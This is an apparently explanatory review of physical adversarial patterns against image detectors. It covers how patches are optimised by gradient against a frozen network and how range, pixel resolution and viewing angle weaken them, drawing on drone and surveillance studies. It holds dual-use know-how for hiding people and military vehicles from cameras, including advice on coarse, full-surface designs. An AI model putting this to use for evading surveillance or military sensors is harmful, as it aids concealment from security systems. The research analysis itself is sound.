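# How range, viewing angle and image resolution limit physical adversarial patterns

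## What a physical adversarial pattern is and what it must survive

A physical adversarial pattern is a printed or painted design that makes an image-recognition system miss or mislabel the object carrying it. An attacker computes the design against a neural network, the type of trained model behind most automated image recognition, and then puts it on a real surface without altering the camera or its software. The best-known early target was a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier gave the sign the wrong label they had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) used a piece of printed cardboard about 40 cm square to hide people from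 a person detector.

In demonstrations like these, the camera was metres or tens of metres away. A drone may view a pattern on the roof of a military vehicle from several hundred metres, or a satellite from several hundred kilometres. At those distances, the recognition software receives a much poorer copy of the printed pattern. The optics and the way the detector operates determine how much poorer the copy is and whether it still works.

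### From pixels to boxes

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name ("car", "person") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the YOLO family, whose basic design many real-time detectors still follow. The system resizes the image to 448 × 448 pixels and passes it once through a network, which divides it into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell proposes two boxes, for a total of 98. The network is trained to make each box's confidence match the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the box's intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Each cell also estimates the probability that the object belongs to each class, and this is multiplied by the box's confidence to give the final score. The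 system then discards every box whose final score falls below a threshold.

Current detectors propose far more boxes. One mode of YOLO26 scores 8,400 candidate positions per image (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Ultralytics YOLO26*). Several candidates usually land on the same car, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and drops those that overlap it heavily. In its default mode, YOLO26 skips this step and directly outputs at most 300 detections.

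The detection threshold affects how far an attacker must lower a car's score to hide it. At a threshold of 0.40, a car that scores 0.90 has to lose more than half its score before the detector stops reporting it. A car that scores 0.45, perhaps because it is small or half in shadow, goes unreported after a loss of 0.06, which a plain sheet of cardboard might cause. The attacker also has to push every candidate box on the car below the threshold, because one remaining box is enough for a detection. This is a reason to expect detectors to resist attack better than classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also describes detectors as the harder target.

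### How an attacker computes a pattern

Training a network means adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs match the right answers. The tool for this is the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. An attacker uses the same tool with the roles swapped. Thys and colleagues froze all the weights of a detector and let only the pixels of a patch vary. They started from random colours, pasted the patch onto people in photographs, ran the detector, and took the highest "objectness" score in the image, meaning the detector's estimate that a box contains any object at all. The gradient then gave the direction in which to change each patch pixel so that this score would fall. In its simplest form one step is

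$$p \leftarrow p - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}, \qquad L = L_{\mathrm{obj}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{nps}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{tv}},$$

where $p$ stands for the patch's pixel values and $\eta$ for a small step size. $L_{\mathrm{obj}}$ is the score to push down. The other two terms keep the patch printable: $L_{\mathrm{nps}}$ grows when the patch uses colours outside a printer's range, and $L_{\mathrm{tv}}$ grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The attacker repeats the step over many photographs.

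Because the photographs show different people in different poses, the result is a universal pattern, one fixed design for all of them. Thys and colleagues also randomly rotated, rescaled and brightened the patch and added noise to it while optimising it. This is a simple version of expectation over transformation (EOT), the standard way to prepare a pattern for varying views.

When patches were pasted onto the people in image files, the detector found 26% of people with the optimised patch, compared with 87% with a patch of random noise. The figure without a patch is 100% because the reference boxes came from the same detector. For the patch printed on cardboard, Thys and colleagues gave no detection rate, only video footage and their own judgement that it worked "quite well".

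### Changing the file and changing the scene

The first attacks on neural networks involved no surface at all. In the example that every introduction to the subject reproduces, including Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a network correctly labels a photograph as a panda. The attacker then adds a faint, noise-like layer to the image file, and the network labels it a gibbon with high confidence. The recipe is

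$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),$$

where $x$ is the image, $L$ is now the network's error and $\epsilon$ is a tiny amount. Every pixel moves by $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the error. No single change is visible to a person, but there are tens of thousands of them and they all push the same way.

The digital attacker controls every pixel, including the background, and computes the change for one particular image after the camera has taken it. A physical pattern covers only the surface it sits on. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that an attacker cannot alter the sky, for example. The pattern also cannot be adjusted once it is in place, so the same design has to work in whatever image results, at a distance and angle that the other side chooses. Eykholt and colleagues add that a camera may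 not register changes as faint as those in the panda image, and that printing introduces errors. However, a physical pattern can be as bold as ink and paint allow, and the successful ones are garish.

Results from image files therefore carry over poorly to physical scenes. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) treat them as a measure of what an attacker could achieve if the imaging chain did not degrade the pattern. Even the ranking of designs can change. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. The strips did better in image files, but the roof patch did better once they had printed both and photographed them from above.

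Much of the research falls between the two cases. Researchers compute a printable pattern but test it by pasting it into images. This test includes only the parts of the imaging chain that the pasting software imitates, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the pattern would work against a camera 500 metres up.

### Kinds of pattern, kinds of attacker

A patch is a flat pattern of limited size on or near the target, such as a vinyl sheet on a truck's roof. It is cheap and removable, but it works only against cameras that can see that face reasonably well. A full-surface texture, or adversarial camouflage, covers most of a three-dimensional object. The attacker optimises it by rendering a 3D model of the object from many sides, and then has to paint or wrap the whole object accurately.

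Most patterns are designed to hide an object by lowering the detector's scores until it no longer reports the object. A decoy makes the detector report something that is not there, or report the object as something else. A pattern designed to hide can also act as a decoy. When Thys and colleagues minimised the "person" class score together with objectness, one of their patches came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Nearly all the work on overhead cameras concerns hiding.

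Attackers also differ in what they know about the target network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network, including its weights, and can use its gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the network but may be able to query it and observe its outputs. Otherwise, the attacker may have to optimise the pattern on another network and hope that it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer is the realistic case against a foreign military sensor. The patch of Thys and colleagues, computed against the detector YOLOv2, transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, which has a different design.

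White-box results usually serve as an upper bound on the threat, but not a strict one. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a roof patch against one detector and one segmentation network (a network that labels every pixel), then tested it on eleven models in simulated aerial images. The patch in printable colours defeated SegFormer-B0, the segmentation network it was optimised against, on 13% of the vehicles that the network had located without the patch. It defeated DeepLabv3, which was not used in the optimisation, on 77%. An unoptimised design of the same size accounted for 17 of those percentage points, too few to explain the gap. Some networks are more fragile than others, and an attacker who cannot test against the real target does not know which kind he faces.

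### Scoring an attack

Two measures recur throughout the literature. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets found without the pattern that the system misses with it. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 parked trucks. With the pattern on their roofs, it misses 20 of those 80:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{20}{80} = 25\%.$$

The 20 trucks that the detector missed even without the pattern do not count, because the pattern cannot have hidden them. If a plain board of the same size makes the detector miss 12 of the other 80, the optimised design accounts for 8 additional misses, or 10 percentage points. Shrestha and colleagues call this difference net attack success. With undetected objects excluded in the same way, the ASR is 74% for the pasted patch of Thys and colleagues and 13% for random noise.

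Mean average precision (mAP) grades a detector's whole ranked list and needs a little more arithmetic. Take four trucks and a detector that returns five boxes which, from highest to lowest score, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The fourth truck has no box. At each right answer, note the share of boxes so far that are right: 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The missed truck contributes zero. Average precision is then

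$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0}{4} \approx 0.69.$$

If a pattern removes the second box, the list becomes right, wrong, right, wrong, and the score falls to (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.42. Averaging this score over object classes gives mAP, and benchmarks often average again over increasingly strict thresholds for box overlap. Scores are well below perfect even on clean images. For example, the five sizes of YOLO26 score 40.9 to 57.5 out of 100 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

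A drop in mAP does not show how many vehicles a pattern hid. If the pattern in the example only lowers the second truck's score below that of the first false alarm, average precision falls from 0.69 to 0.60, even though the detector still reports every truck it reported before. Studies that give only mAP may therefore describe an attack that hides very little.

### The imaging chain

Between the attacker's design file and the numbers that enter the network lie nine steps, and each removes something.

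1. Printing or painting replaces colours that the inks cannot reproduce with duller ones.
2. Light and shade shift the colours, and glare can wash out whole areas of the surface.
3. An oblique viewing angle squeezes the pattern in one direction and hides any part that faces away from the camera.
4. Haze in the air lowers contrast, and turbulence smears and distorts fine detail.
5. Movement of the camera or the target during the exposure wipes out detail along the direction of travel.
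6. The lens spreads every point into a small blot, which merges the finest details with their neighbours.
7. Pixel sampling averages everything inside one pixel's footprint into a single value, so structure finer than about two pixels disappears or turns into false patterns.
8. Camera processing and compression smooth away noise, and with it faint texture that a human viewer would not miss.
9. Resizing to the network's input size discards detail that the sensor had managed to record.

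Even the first step, printing, can make a pattern's colours much duller. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours on the printer they meant to use, scanned it, and compared the scan with the colours they had requested. Average chroma, a measure of how vivid a colour is, fell by nearly half, from 60.1 to 32.7. The last step, resizing the image for the network, can remove detail. If software shrinks a frame 4,000 pixels wide to a network input of 640, a truck that spanned 50 pixels on the sensor spans 8 in the input.

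Contrast losses multiply, so if haze leaves half the contrast of some fine stripes and the lens leaves half of that, a quarter of the original contrast reaches the sensor. Later sharpening can exaggerate the remaining contrast, but it cannot restore stripes that have merged into grey. These losses also degrade the target, but less than the pattern. A truck still appears as a truck-sized rectangle with a shadow long after the 5 cm squares on its roof have blended into one colour. A pattern that relies on fine structure will therefore normally stop working before the detector does.

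### The question to answer

A single success rate cannot describe an object that works at 20 metres and fails at 200. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, propose measuring a patch's "operational envelope" instead, the set of viewing conditions under which one fixed patch succeeds. Write $\theta$ for a particular combination of range, angle, light, weather and camera, $D_0(\theta)$ for the share of targets that the system detects without the pattern, and $D_p(\theta)$ for the share it detects with the pattern. The question is then for which $\theta$ the difference

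$$\Delta(\theta) = D_0(\theta) - D_p(\theta)$$

is clearly above zero, with the same pattern throughout. Yuan and Zhang call this difference attack gain. It can vanish for two quite different reasons. The pattern may have dissolved while the target is still plain, in which case the attack has failed. Or the target may have become so small or faint that the detector misses it anyway, in which case the pattern is superfluous. Raw failure rates lump the second case in with success.

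Even close up, a patch can be limited to a small and irregular range of distances and angles. Yuan and Zhang stuck printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took roughly 300 photographs of each. Within one metre and 15 degrees, the patches produced the intended wrong label in 63% of photographs. The rate fell to 0.2% within one metre but beyond 45 degrees, and to 25% beyond three metres at less than 15 degrees. Between one and three metres, however, the rate was 67% at the steepest angles, higher than for head-on views. With only seven objects, that result may depend more on which objects fell into each group than on the angle. The test used a classifier, so the percentages do not apply to detectors.

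## Range and resolution: how many pixels the pattern gets

Each pixel of a camera covers a fixed angle, so the length it covers on a target grows in proportion to range. A printed pattern has a fixed size, so it spans fewer pixels as the camera moves away. This limits how much of the pattern's detail reaches a detector, even with a perfect lens, clear air and a head-on view.

### From metres to pixels

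An object of length $L$ that faces the camera at range $d$ has a length in the image of

$$L_{\mathrm{px}} = \frac{f L}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, meaning the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. A 50 mm lens in front of pixels 0.005 mm wide has $f = 10{,}000$. The reciprocal, $1/f$, is the instantaneous field of view (IFOV), the angle that one pixel covers. For this camera it is 0.0001 radian, or 0.1 milliradian. Multiplying the IFOV by the range gives the length that one pixel covers at the target. When the camera looks straight down, that length is the ground sample distance (GSD):

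$$g = \mathrm{IFOV} \times d = \frac{d}{f}.$$

Suppose this camera looks down on a truck 7 m long and 2.5 m wide, with a patch 1 m square on its roof.

| Range | Length per pixel | Truck in the image | Patch in the image | Narrowest recordable pair of stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.1 m | 70 × 25 pixels | 10 × 10 pixels | 0.2 m |
| 2 km | 0.2 m | 35 × 12.5 pixels | 5 × 5 pixels | 0.4 m |
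| 5 km | 0.5 m | 14 × 5 pixels | 2 × 2 pixels | 1 m |
| 10 km | 1 m | 7 × 2.5 pixels | 1 × 1 pixel | 2 m |

The number of pixels falls with the square of the range, so the patch has 100 pixels at 1 km and 4 at 5 km. In simulated drone images by Shrestha and colleagues, the median visible area of the target vehicles dropped from 5,455 pixels at an altitude of 20 m to 694 at 60 m, close to the ninefold loss this rule predicts.

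Range enters the formula only as a ratio. A lens with ten times the focal length gives the same image size at ten times the range, so a result from a drone at 50 m is of little use for predicting a satellite's result until both are converted into pixels on the target. Shrestha and colleagues used the same property to test printed patches on toy cars, since shrinking the vehicle and the camera distance by the same factor leaves the number of pixels unchanged. The air, the paint and the motion of the aircraft do not scale in this way. An operator who buys a sharper camera to see trucks better also recovers some of the pattern's detail.

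### The finest detail that gets through

To record alternating light and dark stripes, a sensor needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for each stripe. The last column of the table is calculated from this requirement, called the Nyquist limit. At 5 km, the narrowest pair of stripes the camera can record is as wide as the whole patch.

Even coarser stripes lose some contrast, because each pixel averages the light over its own width. For stripes that shade smoothly from light to dark, with $\nu$ cycles per pixel, the fraction of contrast left after this averaging is

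$$\frac{\sin(\pi\nu)}{\pi\nu}.$$

At four pixels per cycle ($\nu = 0.25$), 90% of the contrast remains. At the Nyquist limit, 64% remains, and at one cycle per pixel, none does. Between those last two points, some contrast survives, but aliasing makes the stripes appear more widely spaced than they are.

Even at the limit of two pixels per cycle, the stripes can disappear if they are badly aligned with the pixel grid. If every pixel covers half a light stripe and half a dark one, all the pixels record the same grey. The attacker cannot control the alignment, because it changes when the truck moves a few centimetres. A pattern that has to work reliably therefore needs cycles somewhat wider than two pixels.

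An attacker designs a patch as a grid of coloured squares, or texels, which is usually much finer than the camera's view of it. Shrestha and colleagues express the mismatch as a ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{R g}{s},$$

where $R$ is the number of texels along one side of the patch, $s$ is the length of that side in metres, and $g$ is the GSD. The ratio $\rho$ is the number of texels, counted along a line, that fall inside one image pixel. Their patch had 256 texels on a side of 2.0 m, which makes each texel 7.8 mm wide. At a GSD of 0.056 m,

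$$\rho = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2.0} \approx 7.2.$$

The patch is therefore about 36 pixels a side in the image (256/7.2). The camera averages the patch's 65,536 texels into about 1,300 pixels, and the narrowest pair of stripes it can record is 11 cm wide, or about 14 texels.

Unless the optimisation accounts for this, much of it will go into detail that never reaches the detector. Shrestha and colleagues prevented this by blurring the patch by an amount set by $\rho$ before pasting it into each training image. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a looser version for a T-shirt patch of 300 × 300 texels, printed 30 cm wide. It estimated each person's distance from the size of their box in the training photograph and blurred the patch more for smaller boxes. On a wide-angle surveillance camera whose pixels each cover 0.8 milliradian, that patch would span about 37 pixels at 10 m,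 roughly as many as the 2 m roof patch gets in the calculation above.

Blurring during design leads the attacker to use coarser structure, but only a larger patch or a sharper camera gives the patch more pixels. To span 36 pixels a side in an image from the camera in the table, a patch would have to be 3.6 m wide at 1 km, which is already wider than the truck, and 18 m wide at 5 km.

### How long the target outlasts the patch

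The Johnson criteria are the usual measure of how much detail a human observer needs. John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, published them in 1958. He related observers' success with military targets to the number of stripe pairs they could resolve across the target's smaller dimension. For an even chance of success, observers needed about one pair to detect that something was there, four to recognise what kind of object it was (such as a truck or a tank), and a little over six to identify the model.

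At two pixels per pair, these figures become 2, 8 and 13 pixels. With good contrast, an observer has an even chance of detecting the 2.5 m wide truck at 12.5 km, recognising it at about 3 km and identifying it at about 2 km. At those ranges, the 1 m patch is 0.8, 3 and 5 pixels wide. The patch therefore has room for only one pair of stripes and part of another at the range where the observer can still recognise the truck.

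Neural detectors have no equally settled scale. The size at which they begin to miss targets depends on their training images, the detection threshold and how much the software shrinks the frame before the network processes it. The network's layout gives a rough idea of that size. For an input 640 pixels square, YOLO26 has 8,400 candidate positions across three grids, and the finest grid has one position every 8 pixels. The truck at 5 km, 14 pixels by 5, would cover about two of those positions even if the image were not shrunk.

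In *EVD4UAV*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) present 6,284 drone photographs taken almost vertically from 50, 70 and 90 m. Their rule for sizing patches implies that the vehicles photographed from 90 m covered at least 2,250 pixels on average, or about 34 by 67 pixels for a vehicle twice as long as it is wide. All three detectors they trained scored an mAP above 0.91 at that altitude, counting a box as correct at an overlap of 0.5. The best, YOLOv8, scored 0.99. If the software shrank the frames from 1,920 pixels wide to YOLOv8's default of 640, such a vehicle measured only 11 by 22 pixels in the network's input.

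Eleven pixels is five or six stripe pairs, between Johnson's figures for recognition and identification, though this does not make the two scales equivalent. The scores from Sun and colleagues show that a detector can work very well on a vehicle 11 pixels wide. They don't establish a minimum size, because Sun and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of photograph, which favours the detector, and even their smallest vehicles were easy targets. The example truck is 11 pixels wide at 2.3 km, where the 1 m patch is about 4 pixels wide.

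### Altitude in a simulated city

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the pattern fails first, using a simulated city where they could set the camera's position exactly. The virtual camera had 1,280 × 720 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 84 degrees, which gives an IFOV of 1.4 milliradians, fourteen times coarser than in the example above. They rendered ten vehicles from altitudes of 20 to 60 m, at viewing angles from 0 to 70 degrees off vertical and from eight compass directions. The weather was clear and there was no motion blur. They used seven of the vehicles to optimise the pattern and the other three, a box truck and two pickups, to test it.

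Shrestha and colleagues optimised the 2 m patch described above, in printable colours, on near-vertical views against SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet at once. An attack on SegFormer-B0 counted as a success if the IoU between the network's outline of the vehicle and the true outline was at least 0.5 without the patch but fell below 0.5 with it. The table gives the results for near-vertical views, with patch widths calculated from the camera's focal length.

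| Altitude | Patch width in the image | Views with the vehicle located without the patch | Successful attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75–47 pixels | 68 | 47 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 47–36 pixels | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 36–28 pixels | 60 | 4 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 28–23 pixels | 55 | 2 | 3.6% |

A failing network cannot explain this decline, because the table includes only views in which SegFormer-B0 had located the vehicle without the patch, and the test excluded vehicles with fewer than 900 visible pixels. An unoptimised design of the same size had almost no effect at any altitude, so the effect that disappeared came from the optimised pattern. The exact percentages are less reliable because they come from 238 views of only three vehicles, and views of the same vehicle are not independent. Shrestha and colleagues found that results varied most between the three vehicles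 in the lowest altitude band, where the attack was strongest.

They consider the trend consistent with the band limit, since a higher camera has a larger $\rho$. This explains the trend's direction, but its steepness is harder to explain. They had blurred the patch for a GSD of 0.056 m, which this camera has at an altitude of about 40 m. The camera should therefore have resolved most of the patch's remaining structure between 30 and 40 m, but the success rate had already fallen from 69% to 18%. Some of this may be contrast lost near the Nyquist limit. The pattern may also have to appear at a particular size in pixels to trigger the network's responses, in which case it could fail even when a person can still see it clearly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

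The curve also describes only one segmentation network. Against RetinaNet, which the patch was also designed to defeat, the success rate was 5.1% over the whole test, compared with 3.4% for the unoptimised design. The curves for the two designs stayed close together at every altitude. The patch had so little effect on this detector from 20 m up that greater distance could hardly reduce it further.

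### Altitude in real photographs

Detectors do show a decline in *EVD4UAV*, where the attacks were much stronger. Sun and colleagues optimised a separate patch against each of three detectors and pasted the patches onto vehicle roofs in their photographs. The patches were 50 pixels wide at 50 m, 40 at 70 m and 30 at 90 m. The table compares each detector's mAP on the original photographs with its mAP under the patch made for it.

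| Detector | No patch: 50 m | No patch: 70 m | No patch: 90 m | Patch: 50 m | Patch: 70 m | Patch: 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| DETR | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The detectors' performance hardly declined with altitude, and all three patches were weakest at 90 m. A plain cover and a square of random noise left every score at 0.90 or above, so covering part of the roof does not explain the lower scores with the patches. The patches did not weaken steadily with altitude, since the YOLOv8 patch lowered scores most at 70 m.

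The patches lost strength at higher altitudes even though they covered at least as much of each vehicle there. A real patch that spans 50 pixels from 50 m would span 36 from 70 m and 28 from 90 m, and the pasted patches were slightly larger than that. A shortage of high-altitude training examples isn't an obvious explanation, because more than half of the 90,886 labelled vehicles are in the 90 m photographs. The resizing method may have contributed to the decline. Sun and colleagues stored each patch at 50 × 50 pixels and shrank it for the higher altitudes, which removes detail in much the same way as distance does.

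They also shrank the YOLOv8 patch further, without optimising it again:

| Altitude | Original width | YOLOv8 mAP | 10 pixels narrower | 20 pixels narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 50 pixels | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 70 m | 40 pixels | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 90 m | 30 pixels | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The patch seems to need both enough pixels and a large enough share of the vehicle. Cutting it from 30 to 20 pixels ended the attack from 90 m, but a 10-pixel cut made no difference from 50 m. A patch 30 pixels wide left a score of 0.84 at 50 m but only 0.40 at 70 m, presumably because vehicles look smaller in photographs taken from higher up, so the same 30 pixels cover more of each one.

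Sun and colleagues pasted the patches into finished photographs, so their results reflect the loss of pixels but few of the other losses in the imaging chain.

### Patterns that cover the whole target

Distance may not be a good defence, because the pattern and the target shrink together. A texture that covers the whole truck gets all of the truck's pixels at any range, 1,750 at 1 km and 70 at 5 km. Distance removes the texture's fine detail, but an attacker who knows roughly how far away the camera will be can design the pattern in metre-wide blocks instead. Coarse patterns are not necessarily weak. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which smooth, low-frequency changes to images carried over better from one network to another than fine-grained changes did.

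The objection is right about the geometry, but it leaves open whether a pattern with so few pixels can do anything that ordinary paint cannot. Sun and colleagues' patches weakened even though they kept covering the same share of the vehicle. That share was less than half, so a full wrap might stay more effective. The number of colours an attacker can choose also falls quickly with range. At 5 km, the truck's roof and bonnet cover 14 by 5 pixels, so the attacker can choose at most 70 colours, one per pixel, and fewer if the design has to tolerate shifts against the pixel grid. At 10 km, the maximum is 17 or 18.

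A design that coarse resembles conventional camouflage, which hides a vehicle with blotches that match the ground. It might well work, but perhaps only because the vehicle blends into the background. To show that the optimisation helped, a test would have to compare the design with plain paint or standard military camouflage on the same vehicle at the same range.

### Why some attacks seem to grow stronger with distance

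Results from ground-level tests are mixed. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, printed 30 patches designed to hide people and took 540 frames with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 m, in varying light and from varying angles. The average precision for people rose from 60% to 85% over a range they describe as 0 to 9 m, so the patches lost much of their effect over that distance. These figures come from a comparison of defences against patches, and the defences may account for some of the recovery. A person 9 m from a phone camera is large and easy to detect, so there is little reason to suspect that distance alone impaired detection.

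Huang and colleagues report the opposite trend for clothing whose pattern covers about 85% of the body. They mounted a surveillance camera 5 m above the ground and filmed a person walking from 5 to 30 m away, in good and in poor light. A detection counted as failed if the label was wrong, the confidence was 0.5 or less, or the box's overlap with the true one was 0.5 or less. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly stayed below the confidence threshold, and YOLOv5 detected the person only sporadically. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR were more reliable close up and got worse at medium and long distances.

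In rendered scenes, YOLOv2 missed 90% of people wearing the texture, compared with 13% to 17% of people wearing plain white, plain grey or random noise. The texture is clearly effective, but it is less clear that its effect grows with distance. A detector can become less confident about people as they get farther away, whatever they are wearing, so it can miss more of them even as the pattern's own effect weakens.

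Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a person in ordinary clothes a score of 0.90 at 10 m and 0.60 at 30 m. Suppose also that the pattern lowers the score by 0.30 at 10 m but only by 0.15 at 30 m.

| Distance | Score in ordinary clothes | Loss due to the pattern | Score with the pattern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | detected |
| 30 m | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 | missed |

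The attack now succeeds at 30 m and fails at 10 m, although the pattern is half as strong at 30 m. Counting only people whom the detector finds without the pattern does not solve the problem, because the detector finds this person at both distances. Using the attack gain $\Delta(\theta)$ does not solve it either, because the gain rises from 0 at 10 m to 1 at 30 m. At 30 m, a striped shirt that lowered the score by 0.11 would also have hidden the person.

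Some of this almost certainly happened in the walking test. Huang and colleagues report that in poor light the detectors lost 2 to 5 m of stable range even without the pattern, and the point of failure with the pattern moved even closer. They attribute the trend to a distant person covering fewer pixels and giving a noisier signal, which makes the detector easier to suppress. By that explanation, the pattern's greater success at a distance is due at least as much to the detector becoming more fragile as to the pattern becoming more powerful.

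The camera's field of view is 87.6 degrees across 1,920 pixels, or about 0.8 milliradian per pixel on average, so a person 1.7 m tall spans roughly 70 pixels at 30 m. Huang and colleagues optimised the pattern on images 416 pixels square. If their software also shrank the test frames to a width of 416 pixels, the person at 30 m was about 15 pixels tall in the detector's input.

The result in good light is harder to judge. Huang and colleagues describe the detectors as stable without the pattern across their "effective ranges", so ordinary misses probably do not explain it. But a detector's score can drift from 0.90 towards 0.60 while it still finds the person, and the walking test had no control with an unoptimised garment. The paper shows the test's results as scatter plots of individual detections, with no success rate for each distance. Its discussion extends the claim of high effectiveness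 to 40 m, although the walk ended at 30 m. The camera's downward angle also changed from 45 degrees at 5 m to about 9.5 degrees at 30 m, so the view of the person became more frontal as the distance grew.

A separate simulation in *AdvSerial* measured how baseline detection worsens with darkness rather than distance. At 8 to 12 m, the detector failed to detect people without the pattern 5.6% of the time on a sunny day and 30.6% on a clear night. With the texture optimised against YOLOv2, the failure rates were 41.7% and 79.2%. The failure rate at night was therefore 37.5 percentage points higher with the pattern and 25 points higher without it. The gap between patterned and ordinary clothing grew by 12.5 points, from 36.1 to 48.6, which is a third of the increase in the raw failure rate. The detector's narrower margins at night might also account for some of that growth.

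The baseline can also fail at close range. When Shrestha and colleagues photographed their toy cars without patches, SegFormer-B0 outlined the car acceptably in five of the six farthest frames but in none of the closest ones. RetinaNet still detected the car with high confidence in almost all of them. The car filled much more of the close frames than any vehicle did in the training images, which may explain the segmentation failures, although the toy car's appearance may also have contributed. A network handles a limited range of target sizes well, and a pattern can benefit when the target is too small or too large.

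The two altitude studies are more informative about the pattern itself because the models reliably found vehicles without it. In the simulated city, SegFormer-B0 had located every vehicle included in the results, and the detectors in *EVD4UAV* scored above 0.91 at every altitude. The patterns weakened in both studies as the camera climbed. However, these patterns were patches, and one that covers most of the body, like the texture in *AdvSerial*, might remain effective at greater distances. Testing this would require someone to walk the same route in the patterned clothes, in ordinary clothes and in clothes with an unoptimised pattern of the same colours, with the detector's scores reported for all three at each distance.

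## Viewing angle: foreshortening, hidden surfaces and curved bodies

A roof patch covers the most pixels when the camera is directly above it. Drones and satellites often view it at an angle, and it then covers fewer pixels because the roof is tilted relative to the camera and the distance to the vehicle is greater than the camera's altitude. A camera near the ground may not see the roof at all.

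### How a flat roof shrinks in the image

The off-nadir angle $\theta$ is the angle between the camera's line of sight and straight down. Over flat ground, the distance from a camera at altitude $h$ to the vehicle is

$$d = \frac{h}{\cos\theta}.$$

Take a square roof panel with sides of length $s$, one pair running towards the camera and the other pair running across its view. The sides that run across keep their full apparent length, so each spans

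$$\frac{f s}{d} = \frac{f s}{h}\cos\theta$$

pixels. The sides that run towards the camera also look shorter because the panel is tilted, an effect called foreshortening. This multiplies their length by a second $\cos\theta$. The number of pixels on the panel is the product of the two lengths:

$$N(\theta) = \frac{f s}{h}\cos\theta \times \frac{f s}{h}\cos^2\theta = N(0)\cos^3\theta.$$

Foreshortening contributes one of the three cosine factors, and the longer distance contributes the other two because it shortens both pairs of sides. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so one eighth of the pixels remain. At 70 degrees about 4% remain.

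The table applies this to a patch that spans 36 pixels a side when seen from directly overhead, as the 2 m patch of Shrestha and colleagues does from an altitude of 40 m. The last column treats a truck as a box 2.5 m wide and 3 m high, with the camera off to one side.

| Off-nadir angle | Patch in the image | Patch pixels left | Truck pixels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 36 × 36 pixels | 100% | 100% |
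| 30° | 31 × 27 pixels | 65% | 110% |
| 45° | 25 × 18 pixels | 35% | 78% |
| 60° | 18 × 9 pixels | 12.5% | 38% |
| 70° | 12 × 4 pixels | 4% | 17% |

The truck loses fewer pixels than the patch because its side comes into view as its roof appears to narrow. At 60 degrees, the patch covers a third as much of the visible truck as it did from overhead. This smaller share should weaken the patch further, since tests by Sun and colleagues suggested that a patch must cover enough of the vehicle as well as enough pixels.

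The loss of detail is also greater along the view than across it. At 60 degrees, the narrowest pair of stripes the camera can record is twice as wide as from overhead if the stripes repeat across the view, and four times as wide if they repeat along it. For the patch in the table, the limit rises from 11 cm to 22 cm across the view and 45 cm along it.

The pixel count falls with the cube of the cosine when the camera keeps its altitude. If a drone instead stays at a constant distance from the vehicle, the count falls only with the cosine, because of foreshortening, and at 60 degrees half the pixels remain.

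### Success by angle in the simulated city

In the simulated city, oblique views put the camera as far as 180 m from the vehicle. The table gives Shrestha and colleagues' results by angle for the same patch against SegFormer-B0. The last column is calculated for the middle of each angle band.

| Off-nadir angle | Views with the vehicle located without the patch | ASR | Roof pixels left |
|---|---|---|---|
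| 0–10° | 357 | 28.9% | 99% |
| 10–20° | 217 | 22.6% | 90% |
| 20–30° | 192 | 17.2% | 74% |
| 30–40° | 394 | 7.4% | 55% |
| 40–50° | 328 | 4.0% | 35% |
| 50–60° | 228 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 60–70° | 80 | 0% | 8% |

The unoptimised design of the same size had almost no effect at any angle, so the effect that faded came from the optimised pattern. However, Shrestha and colleagues optimised the patch only on views within 8 degrees of vertical, because they assumed a camera pointing almost straight down. The curve therefore combines the effects of losing pixels and of optimising without oblique views, in which the patch appears squeezed.

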